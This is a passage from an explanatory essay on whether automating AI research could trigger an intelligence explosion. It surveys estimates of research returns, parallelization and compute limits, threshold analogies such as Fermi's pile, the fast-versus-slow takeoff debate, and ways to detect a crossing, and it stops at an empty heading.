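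Tadepalli made the newest estimate, in October 2026. The cost of running a model is a better measure here than the cost of training it, because it determines how many AI researchers a company can have. But the data on running costs cover only a few models over a short period, so Tadepalli pooled an estimate based on them with three based on training. In the pooled estimate, efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates is 1.07. Tadepalli's version of the loop also has a second condition, which concerns how quickly AI learns to do new kinds of research task. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew their inputs from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy to support one.

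Tadepalli also compares earlier estimates. In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how often software efficiency had doubled in several areas with the growth in research inputs, and estimated r at 1 to 4. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used data on computer vision to put r at 1.2. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues found 0.83 for computer chess. Cunningham and colleagues use a rough figure of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year.

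| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | About 1 | None given |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
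| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The lowest estimate is for chess programs, whose progress is the best documented because their ratings track improvement over time. The other fields offer only an average rate. But chess programs are very different from language models, so the better data is only a weak reason to prefer the lower estimate.

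### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate that if these estimates are right, each doubling of software quality would take only 76% as long as the one before. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central values across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and 1/1.31 is about 0.76.

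For progress to become ten times faster, software quality has to double about 8.5 times, which Chan and colleagues round up to 9. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, because that is how long software improvements alone currently take to halve the compute needed for training. The nine doublings together take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

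The arithmetic is right, but the same assumptions imply that software quality becomes infinite after about 19 months. The equation must therefore stop holding very soon after the tenfold speed-up, if not before.

The value of λ is also implausible. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which would mean that the new researchers contributed more than the old ones and nobody duplicated any work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and blame limited data. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is still about right even if neither number is. In that case the estimate of r would hold, but the 17 months depend on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 1 and β shrinks in proportion, keeping r at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If λ is 0.5, it takes about 44.

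The result is even more sensitive to r. With Tadepalli's 1.07, λ at 1 and the same first doubling, the tenfold speed-up would take more than seven years. Software quality would have to double about 50 times, roughly a million-billion-fold improvement, and AI might well reach its limits first. An r slightly above 1 is therefore enough for acceleration in principle, but may not be enough for an intelligence explosion.

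### Problems with the data

These estimates draw on a period when AI companies were rapidly adding chips, and some of the apparent gains from better software may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, greatly improves large training runs but helps small ones much less. Researchers would have gained less from inventing it if the stock of chips had stayed fixed.

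Tadepalli describes a study in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without certain innovations. The researchers accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. The remaining improvements multiply to only about 2.6-fold over eleven years. Dividing that growth rate by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth gives an r of about 0.1. The same method gives about 1.4 with Tadepalli's preferred measure, the falling price of running models at a fixed level of performance. The choice of measure can therefore decide whether the estimate of r is above or below 1.

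Cunningham and colleagues suggest a reason not to rely on the lowest figure. Because companies were adding so much compute, researchers may have had little reason to look for algorithms other than those that work best at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have found improvements suited to it. We can't tell from the historical record whether they would have, because compute grew throughout.

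Researchers also need compute for experiments. When Ho and Whitfill measured research input by OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025 instead of counting papers, they gave compute about two thirds of the weight. Their figures imply an r of about 0.96. They also calculate that if compute stays fixed and only the number of AI researchers grows, all their estimates should be cut to a third, which puts them all below 1. This correction assumes that extra labour can partly make up for missing compute, but the evidence on that is unclear. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got different answers from two versions of their model.

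Counting papers or authors is also a poor way to measure research labour, because it misses much of the work of training models inside companies, as well as ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network. Work in computer vision heavily inspired that technique, but a count of language papers leaves out the people who did that work. Missing some researchers doesn't bias r if their numbers grew as fast as those of the researchers counted. But Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research in companies. If so, adding academics to their company figures would show slower growth in effort for the same progress, which would make r higher.

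Correcting other omissions would also raise r. Most estimates cover only the first stage of training, leaving out later stages and better tools for using finished models. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If no crowd of mediocre researchers can replace an exceptional one, then making AI more capable adds more to research than the equation accounts for. But Ho and Whitfill point out that AI's intelligence may have grown much more slowly than its efficiency, so an r based on intelligence could be lower.

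### Limits on working in parallel

The equation was designed for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and the level of technology grow by a few percent a year. Nobody has tested it in a case where research labour grows a thousandfold in a short time.

The model gives absurd results when AI first takes over the research. Replacing a few thousand people with 20 million AI researchers would multiply research labour by more than a thousand. With λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase alone would make progress about 16,000 times faster, and software that now takes 4.5 months to double in quality would double in about 12 minutes. With λ at 0.5, progress would still be 32 times faster and a doubling would take about four days, although a single training run can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues avoid such results by starting their calculation from today's pace, which leaves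 out the initial jump in the workforce.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) traces the underlying problem to the equation's lack of any limit on how much research people or machines can usefully do at once. A lower λ makes extra researchers less useful, but in the equation enough of them can still produce any speed of progress. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over.

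AI research has similar limits. Many steps in an experiment depend on the results of earlier steps, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work, combine what they learn and avoid repeating one another, since two teams that independently write the same paper add only as much knowledge as one.

Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the equation, meaning tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at the same time. A system for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. At any moment, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means to use them all. There are then three possibilities if r is above 1:

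- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, and the usual conclusion holds.
- It improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, and an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- It improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth. Automation may make progress faster, but the pace doesn't keep rising.

Trammell's model also has no self-sustaining acceleration if r is below 1. So his argument can only weaken the r-based case for an intelligence explosion, though he still expects that automating research will probably lead to one.

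AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, because copies of a model start out with the same knowledge, need no training period, and can share code and experimental records directly. Trammell agrees that this could allow a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, but a fast-growing workforce could still reach the new limit. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, the physicist who argued with him about it. Developers may eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than a human team, but for now they are less varied.

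Few people have studied empirically how much these limits matter. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. This would show at what group size additional agents start to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools let more of them contribute.

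## What threshold has to be crossed

An r above 1 is a threshold for the strength of feedback, meaning how much further improvement each improvement brings. Many writers on the intelligence explosion use "the threshold" for something else. Some mean a level of ability, such as AI that outdoes every human researcher. Others mean a degree of automation, such as AI research that no longer needs people. AI could reach these points years apart, so it matters which one a forecast is about.

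### Von Neumann's machines and Fermi's pile

The idea of a threshold is older than Good's 1965 paper. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann considered machines that build other machines from a stock of parts. A machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes, which suggests that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. But living things descend from much simpler ancestors. Von Neumann reconciled the two facts by proposing a minimum complexity below which a machine can build only simpler machines. Above it, a machine can build others more complex than itself, and complexity can keep growing with each generation. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, though he admitted nobody yet knew how to measure complexity.

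Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that von Neumann was looking for the minimum complexity machines need to evolve by natural selection. He thought copying alone was trivial, since crystals do it without growing more complex. A later mathematical paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, proves that in most cases each descendant has strictly less capacity to produce offspring than its parent, and gives the requirements for avoiding this decline.

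Von Neumann's argument is a good answer to the claim that a machine can't design something better than itself. But it doesn't establish how much better each generation would be or how long it would take to arrive. Evolution, for example, has been producing more complex organisms for billions of years without an explosion.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) used a comparison that does involve speed: the pile of uranium and graphite bricks that the physicist Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The key number, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If k is 0.9, then 100 neutrons lead to 90 more, then 81, and so on. The reaction dies out, but the total reaches about 1,000 neutrons, ten times the original number.

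Fermi's team raised k by pulling out a rod that absorbed neutrons, a little at a time. After each pull but the last, the neutron level rose and then steadied. The last pull brought k to 1.0006, and the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

With k at 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations of neutrons. It took as long as two minutes because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products. The neutrons that emerged at once had a k of only 0.9946, so the reaction couldn't grow until the late ones arrived. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached a k of 1.0006, Yudkowsky notes, the pile would have doubled its output every tenth of a second. The speed of growth past the threshold therefore also depends on the generation time, which for AI is the time between an improved system and the improved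 successor it helps to build.

The comparison has limits, and Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean it as an argument by analogy. An AI might find ways around whatever was holding it back, whereas uranium bricks don't push the rod back out. Fermi also understood the physics well enough to calculate that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI researchers have nothing close to that understanding. Splitting an atom in the pile made the next one almost no harder to split, but each discovery in AI leaves fewer easy ones, so AI's k could rise above 1 and then fall back.

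*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that the pile is also easy to confuse with the history of nuclear weapons. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. That jump came from replacing chemical reactions with nuclear ones, which release vastly more energy, and there was no energy source in between. Chain reactions don't explain it, since older explosives relied on them too. The pile shows how a process can have a threshold, but the bomb's sudden arrival is no reason to expect AI to arrive suddenly.

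### Ability and automation

Good set his threshold at a machine that far outdoes everyone at everything. The philosopher David Chalmers set a lower one, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which he called AI+. Many people now set it lower still, at AI that does AI research as well as people do. None of these levels guarantees an explosion. Chalmers saw that his argument also needed an assumption about feedback, that any increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. He called this the proportionality thesis.

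An explosion might not need such an able machine either. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, after trying roughly 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. An AI worse at research than human computer scientists could make up for it by trying far more ideas. Unlike evolution, it could also immediately use each improvement to search for the next. But he allows that such an AI might make no progress without an impractical amount of computing. A program that speeds up other programs doesn't become superintelligent by being run on itself repeatedly.

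Automation is a better-defined threshold than intelligence, though it can mean either that AI could do the research or that it actually does. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as people's for the same cost. Companies might still employ people after that, because of regulation or because they are slow to change. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was describing something like automatability in May 2026, when he gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

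Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on the feedback, and ability and automation matter because they strengthen it. Removing the last person from the work would matter, since people can't work much faster than they do now, but a fully automated company would still slow down if r were below 1. A company that kept some people could in principle accelerate without adding staff or chips, provided that their work didn't hold up the rest.

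### Adding up the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues measure feedback with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. In their basic model, better algorithms affect the rate of further improvement in two ways. They affect it directly, because existing discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

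To get the strength of a path, they multiply the elasticities along it. To get the total feedback, they add the paths. Suppose that algorithms become 1% better, with chips and human staff fixed:

- Directly, this raises the amount of improvement per month by 0.4%.
- It also makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises monthly improvement by 0.8%. The path contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4%.

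The total is 0.8, so when the algorithms become 1% better, the monthly gain grows by only 0.8%. The percentage rate of progress therefore falls slightly and will keep falling. If each 1% of capability instead raised monthly improvement by 1.4%, the total would be 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, and the percentage rate would rise. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is a total of 1. In the fully automated case of the previous section, the two paths contribute 1 − β and λ, which add up to more than 1 exactly when r is above 1.

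This approach has the advantage of also working before full automation, and other paths can be added to it. For example, more capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable still. This already happens at AI companies, though more slowly than improvement through better software.

Cheaper inference offers another path, because it lets a company run more AI researchers. This could push the total over 1 even if the main path fell short, but the effect seems weak at the moment. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. They found the first improvements cheaply, but mostly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People took longer to run out of ideas, and each 1% of speed-up cost them about $2,500.

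### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score. Across past models, 1% more training compute has been associated with a gain of about 0.065 points, and they assume that 1% better algorithms would have the same effect. Because they put r at about 1, a company that improves its algorithms by 1% then needs 1% more research effort to keep progressing at the same percentage rate. The 0.065-point gain must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1%, which is about 15% per point (1 ÷ 0.065).

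Recently, each one-point increase in a model's score has corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, which is about what 9% per point compounds to over 16 points. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

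Several things suggest 9% is too high. The staff probably overestimated their gain, and they were describing another model, Mythos Preview. Research needs compute as well as labour, so making people four times as productive doesn't multiply total research effort by four.

But the figure is an average over 16 points, and the effect of each point has probably been growing. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 2% each, the last eight must have raised it by about 17% each to reach the same fourfold total. That would put the latest models above the threshold, even though the average is below it.

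The threshold is no more certain than the 9%. It depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of that rate from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows the threshold their formula gives for each estimate, with their other figures unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per point |
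|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | First stage of training, small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | First stage of training, frontier models | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the paper) | First stage of training | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a 9% gain per point would be enough. But the calculation assumes that research inputs have grown threefold a year, and they may have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would mean that each unit of research has achieved less than the calculation implies, so the threshold should be higher.

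Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose". They are least certain about the effect of capability on algorithmic progress, and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation gives some reason to think that AI had not crossed the threshold by mid-2026, but it can't show that the threshold is far away.

AI could also cross the threshold only temporarily, or only for some kinds of work. Suppose that running a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that step came to need no compute, the total would only halve, and progress would stall until AI could improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making finished models run faster, and less with new model designs. AI's progress could accelerate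 in improving algorithms, and perhaps in mathematics and programming, but not in most of the work in the economy.

### Crossing without a visible speed-up

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold but includes the delay before an improvement pays off. Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, defines a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

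R = χa/σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 10%, 60% of that benefit reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 5% harder. R is then (10 × 0.6) ÷ 5, or 1.2, and the gains build on one another. If only 40% of the benefit gets through, R is 0.8 and the gains fade.

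In this example, a company could cross the threshold by getting better at checking and using what its AI produces, with no change in the AI's ability. It could also keep people in the process, as long as their involvement didn't reduce the benefit much.

Crossing the threshold might go unnoticed at first because amplification is very slow when R is only just above 1. Suppose that R is 1.1, research gets harder by 20% a year, and improvements take six months to take effect. By Burtsev's formula, a small advantage would take almost 40 years to double. Doing research faster would help, but however fast it went, the doubling would still take more than three and a half years unless the six-month delay also became shorter.

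Progress can also be fast when R is below 1. Doubling a company's staff and chips might double its pace of progress, but it would also use up the easy ideas twice as fast, so R needn't change. Feedback too weak to sustain itself still adds to progress, just as the pile multiplied its neutrons before it went critical. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, if each point raises productivity by 9%, the feedback is a little under 60% of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. With training compute fixed and all other research inputs growing as before, algorithms would eventually improve more than twice as fast as they would without the feedback, but the pace would then stay constant.

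Burtsev simulates five cases that differ only in a. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI with broad competence across many kinds of task.

| Feedback (a) | Reproduction number R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | Always below 1 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | Slightly above 1 for a time before AGI | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | Above 1 until after AGI | 8.4 | 2.7 |
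| 15 | Above 1 until after superintelligence | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates aren't forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to fit surveys of experts and nobody has measured the other quantities. In the third case, R peaks at about 1.06 and drops below 1 well before AGI, yet AGI still arrives 11 years sooner than with no feedback, so even a brief crossing can have lasting effects. In every case R eventually falls towards zero, because the model assumes that any one approach to AI has a limit and that progress gets ever harder near it. A new approach could raise the limit and start another burst of progress.

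The industry as a whole might cross the threshold even if no single company does. Suppose there are two companies, and each improvement at one leads to 0.8 of a further improvement there and 0.3 at its rival, which copies its ideas or hires its staff. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. In Burtsev's simulations of several developers, the group that shared most freely went from AGI to superintelligence fastest, in 2.8 years, although it put in the least research effort.

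### Whether the crossing would be sudden

Researchers have argued for years about whether AI will cross the threshold suddenly or gradually. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question on a blog in 2008 and later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden crossing.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a sudden crossing is human evolution. Successive large gains in our ancestors' intelligence did not each take ten times as long as the last, which suggests that intelligence doesn't become drastically harder to improve as it increases. People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their brains, but an AI could rewrite its software or obtain more computers within days. He expected a single project to pull ahead, because with large enough returns even a seven-day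 lead could be decisive. Bostrom also expected a sudden change. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined a fast takeoff as taking minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries, and he thought a slow takeoff improbable.

Hanson started from the economy. In Yudkowsky's summary, which Hanson had not confirmed, the world is already full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries, and this has produced steady exponential growth. Any one AI would contribute only a tiny part of the progress in computer science. If AI systems could also trade improvements with one another, no project could keep a large lead for long. Hanson still predicted that the world economy would eventually double somewhere between once a month and once a year, but he expected growth to reach that rate gradually.

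Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, then took over the defense of the gradualist view, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. The slightly worse one would already have transformed the economy, so superintelligence would not arrive in an otherwise ordinary world. In response to the evidence from evolution, he argues that natural selection wasn't optimizing for the ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies work toward useful abilities all along.

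Christiano also proposed a test, by which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today. A slow takeoff would fit the usual historical pattern. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, found that output has rarely doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The exceptions it found were all before 3000 BC.

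So far, automation has been gradual. Measures of automation at Anthropic and OpenAI rose steeply during 2026, but neither company reported a single moment of sudden change. This is evidence against the idea that AI would do little until one breakthrough triggered rapid progress. Several developers are advancing side by side, as Hanson expected, although they keep many of their methods secret, as Yudkowsky expected.

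The economic half of Christiano's prediction has not come true yet. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes how other parts of the economy could hold back AI's effect on output until AI was almost able to transform everything. Takeoff would then fail Christiano's test even though AI had improved smoothly.

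The record of 2025 and 2026 also can't show what happens beyond the threshold, because AI probably hasn't crossed it. Fermi's pile also behaved predictably below its threshold. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how quickly feedback would go from slightly too weak to very strong. Christiano will have been right about the crossing if the productivity gain from each point of capability rises from 9% to 15% over several years and then continues to rise slowly, while Yudkowsky will have been closer if a single new model doubles that gain. Even a gradual crossing might not leave people much time. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which progress is continuous, yet AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years, and becomes far better than people within another year.

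### How to detect a crossing

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) prove that AI capability would go to infinity in finite time if its rate of improvement rose more than proportionally with capability, for example if doubling capability always made improvement three times as fast. They suggest that companies estimate this relationship from their own logs and watch for the point where it becomes more than proportional.

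The estimate is hard to interpret because an index point has no fixed meaning. A steady yearly gain in points represents exponential growth in ability if each point multiplies ability by a fixed amount. Jafari and colleagues fix a standard unit, which makes results comparable but doesn't show that the unit is the right one. A company's logs also mix the effects of better AI with those of new chips and staff. Burtsev therefore argues that a rising benchmark score alone isn't enough to establish that the threshold has been crossed. That requires evidence that each gain in AI's research ability contributes more to the next gain than the previous one did.

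The most direct way to find out is for a company to randomly assign research teams either its newest model or the previous one, keep their chips the same, and compare how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues ask for such a trial, which would replace the 9% estimate with a measurement. They also want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and inference. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

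Spending on inference could be especially informative. In one version of the model, the productivity gain from a point of capability equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, according to older studies. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend half of its research budget on running AI researchers if that number is 0.3, and all of it if the number is 0.15. Nobody outside the companies knows the current share, and the older studies may not apply to today's models. But a company's accounts are easier to check than its staff's impressions of their own productivity.

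Anthropic's safety policy tests for a doubling in the pace of progress, so it might not detect the start of self-sustaining acceleration. The company could cross that threshold while its pace still looked normal.

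## Limits set by computing power, data and human work

A company could cross the threshold and stall soon afterwards, because feedback weakens when an input to research runs short. Better software gives a company more AI researchers, but it doesn't supply more chips for testing their ideas, more human expertise for them to learn from, or more people for the tasks that AI can't do.

### Why ideas need chips

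Researchers can't reliably predict which changes to a training recipe will help, so they have to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of the compute OpenAI used for R&D in 2024 went to the final training runs of its models. The rest went to experiments and other training that never directly reached a product.

If a company's research workforce grew a thousandfold but its supply of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much compute. How much this would matter depends on how far thinking can replace experimenting. With more time to think, researchers can design experiments better, stop the hopeless ones early and learn more from each result. Labour and compute are substitutes if this works well enough, but complements, like drivers and lorries, if extra thinking is of little use without extra experiments.

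Economists measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which a company minimising its costs would increase its compute per employee if wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make research go at any speed. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits how fast research can go. At zero, research needs them in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing without more compute.

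Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out the maximum speed for several values, assuming that labour and compute start out equally important:

| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible progress with today's chips and unlimited AI researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's pace |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
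| 1 or more | No maximum |

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is about 0.7 for US manufacturing. If computing power and researchers substituted for each other in the same way in AI research, then with a fixed amount of computing power, no number of AI researchers could make progress much more than six times as fast, and the pace would then fall as ideas got harder to find.

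### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year, and looked at how research compute per employee changed as wages rose and computing got cheaper.

The basic version of the estimate measures compute in raw calculations and gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes. The other version measures compute by how many experiments near the size of a frontier training run a company can afford, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is not statistically different from zero, so labour and compute are close to perfect complements in this version.

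The two versions disagree because they imply opposite trends in prices. One version uses the price of a calculation, which fell steeply relative to wages while companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Buyers do this when they can easily replace labor with compute. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. If compute was getting more expensive in this sense and its share of spending still grew, companies had no good replacement for it.

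The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although the second version is supposed to measure the effect of that number. The ratio also fits poorly with Epoch AI's 90% figure, though the two sources may separate research from training differently. The first version's result is also uncertain, because it fell from well above 1 (2.58) to just below it (0.89) when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way.

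In their model, if the elasticity is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But in that case, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI.

### Ways around a shortage of chips

Forethought argues that this model is wrong to hold compute fixed as an input, because what researchers need is experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Software progress would then increase both inputs.

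Better algorithms help less if experiments have to keep up with the frontier. They also make frontier models more capable, so an experiment that uses 1% of the compute of the largest training run still uses 1% after the algorithms improve. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments that are tiny compared with the final run.

There is some evidence that extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power isn't zero, because at zero no number of extra researchers could have made up for the missing experiments. But we can't tell from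 it whether the elasticity is 0.8 or 1.2.

Some ways of improving AI need few or no large experiments. For example, a company can write better software around a finished model or improve the data it trains models on. If one of these methods produces enough progress, a shortage of chips for the methods that do need large experiments won't matter.

Forethought also doubts that manufacturing is a useful guide. Studies of factories cover cases where labour per machine varied by a factor of about two, not a thousand, and they measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. Eight AI researchers, surveyed on how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher, gave a median answer of six times. Forethought thinks a maximum below 10 times today's pace is implausible and that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

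Forethought concludes that compute probably wouldn't hold back the early stages of an explosion. But under the same formula, limited compute slows progress noticeably quite early. With a thousand times as much research labour, progress would be 32 times as fast if the elasticity were 1, and about 10 times as fast if it were 0.83. Forethought tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that, despite the shortage of compute, better software alone would do as much within a year as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

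### Gains that appear only at large scale

Chips may also limit progress in a way that better experiments can't fix, because some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Tadepalli drew on for results, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues replaced parts of a small modern transformer with their older equivalents and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the modern parts cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, all the post-2012 changes they tested, including the transformer itself, made small models about 8 times as efficient. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

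The researchers trained models of various sizes to find out where the rest came from. The LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer, needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If that trend continued up to the large training runs of 2023, the LSTM would need hundreds of times as much compute. A better balance between model size and the amount of data also helps more at large scale.

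Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain in total, about half the figure Tadepalli quotes for the same study. By either figure, almost all of the gain depends on scale.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older design new models are compared with. Transformers with a later improvement called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each word, are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any size. If a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts model every year, its models become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but they stay about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison there is no progress. A company with a fixed stock of chips would get the twofold gain once, when it switched to mixture of experts.

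If algorithms would have improved only half as fast without growth in training compute, then r, the returns to research effort, should be half as large. Halving r would put every central estimate given earlier below 1. Forethought, which is otherwise optimistic about getting past bottlenecks, accepts that this could "very plausibly" prevent a software intelligence explosion.

The size of the effect is uncertain, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. Gundlach and colleagues also tested no changes to training data and nothing invented after 2023. They warn that researchers with few chips might overlook an algorithm that looks mediocre in small tests. But they tested only small models themselves and still found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, so researchers might be able to spot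 such algorithms by measuring how results change with scale instead of relying on a single test.

### Data and automatic checking

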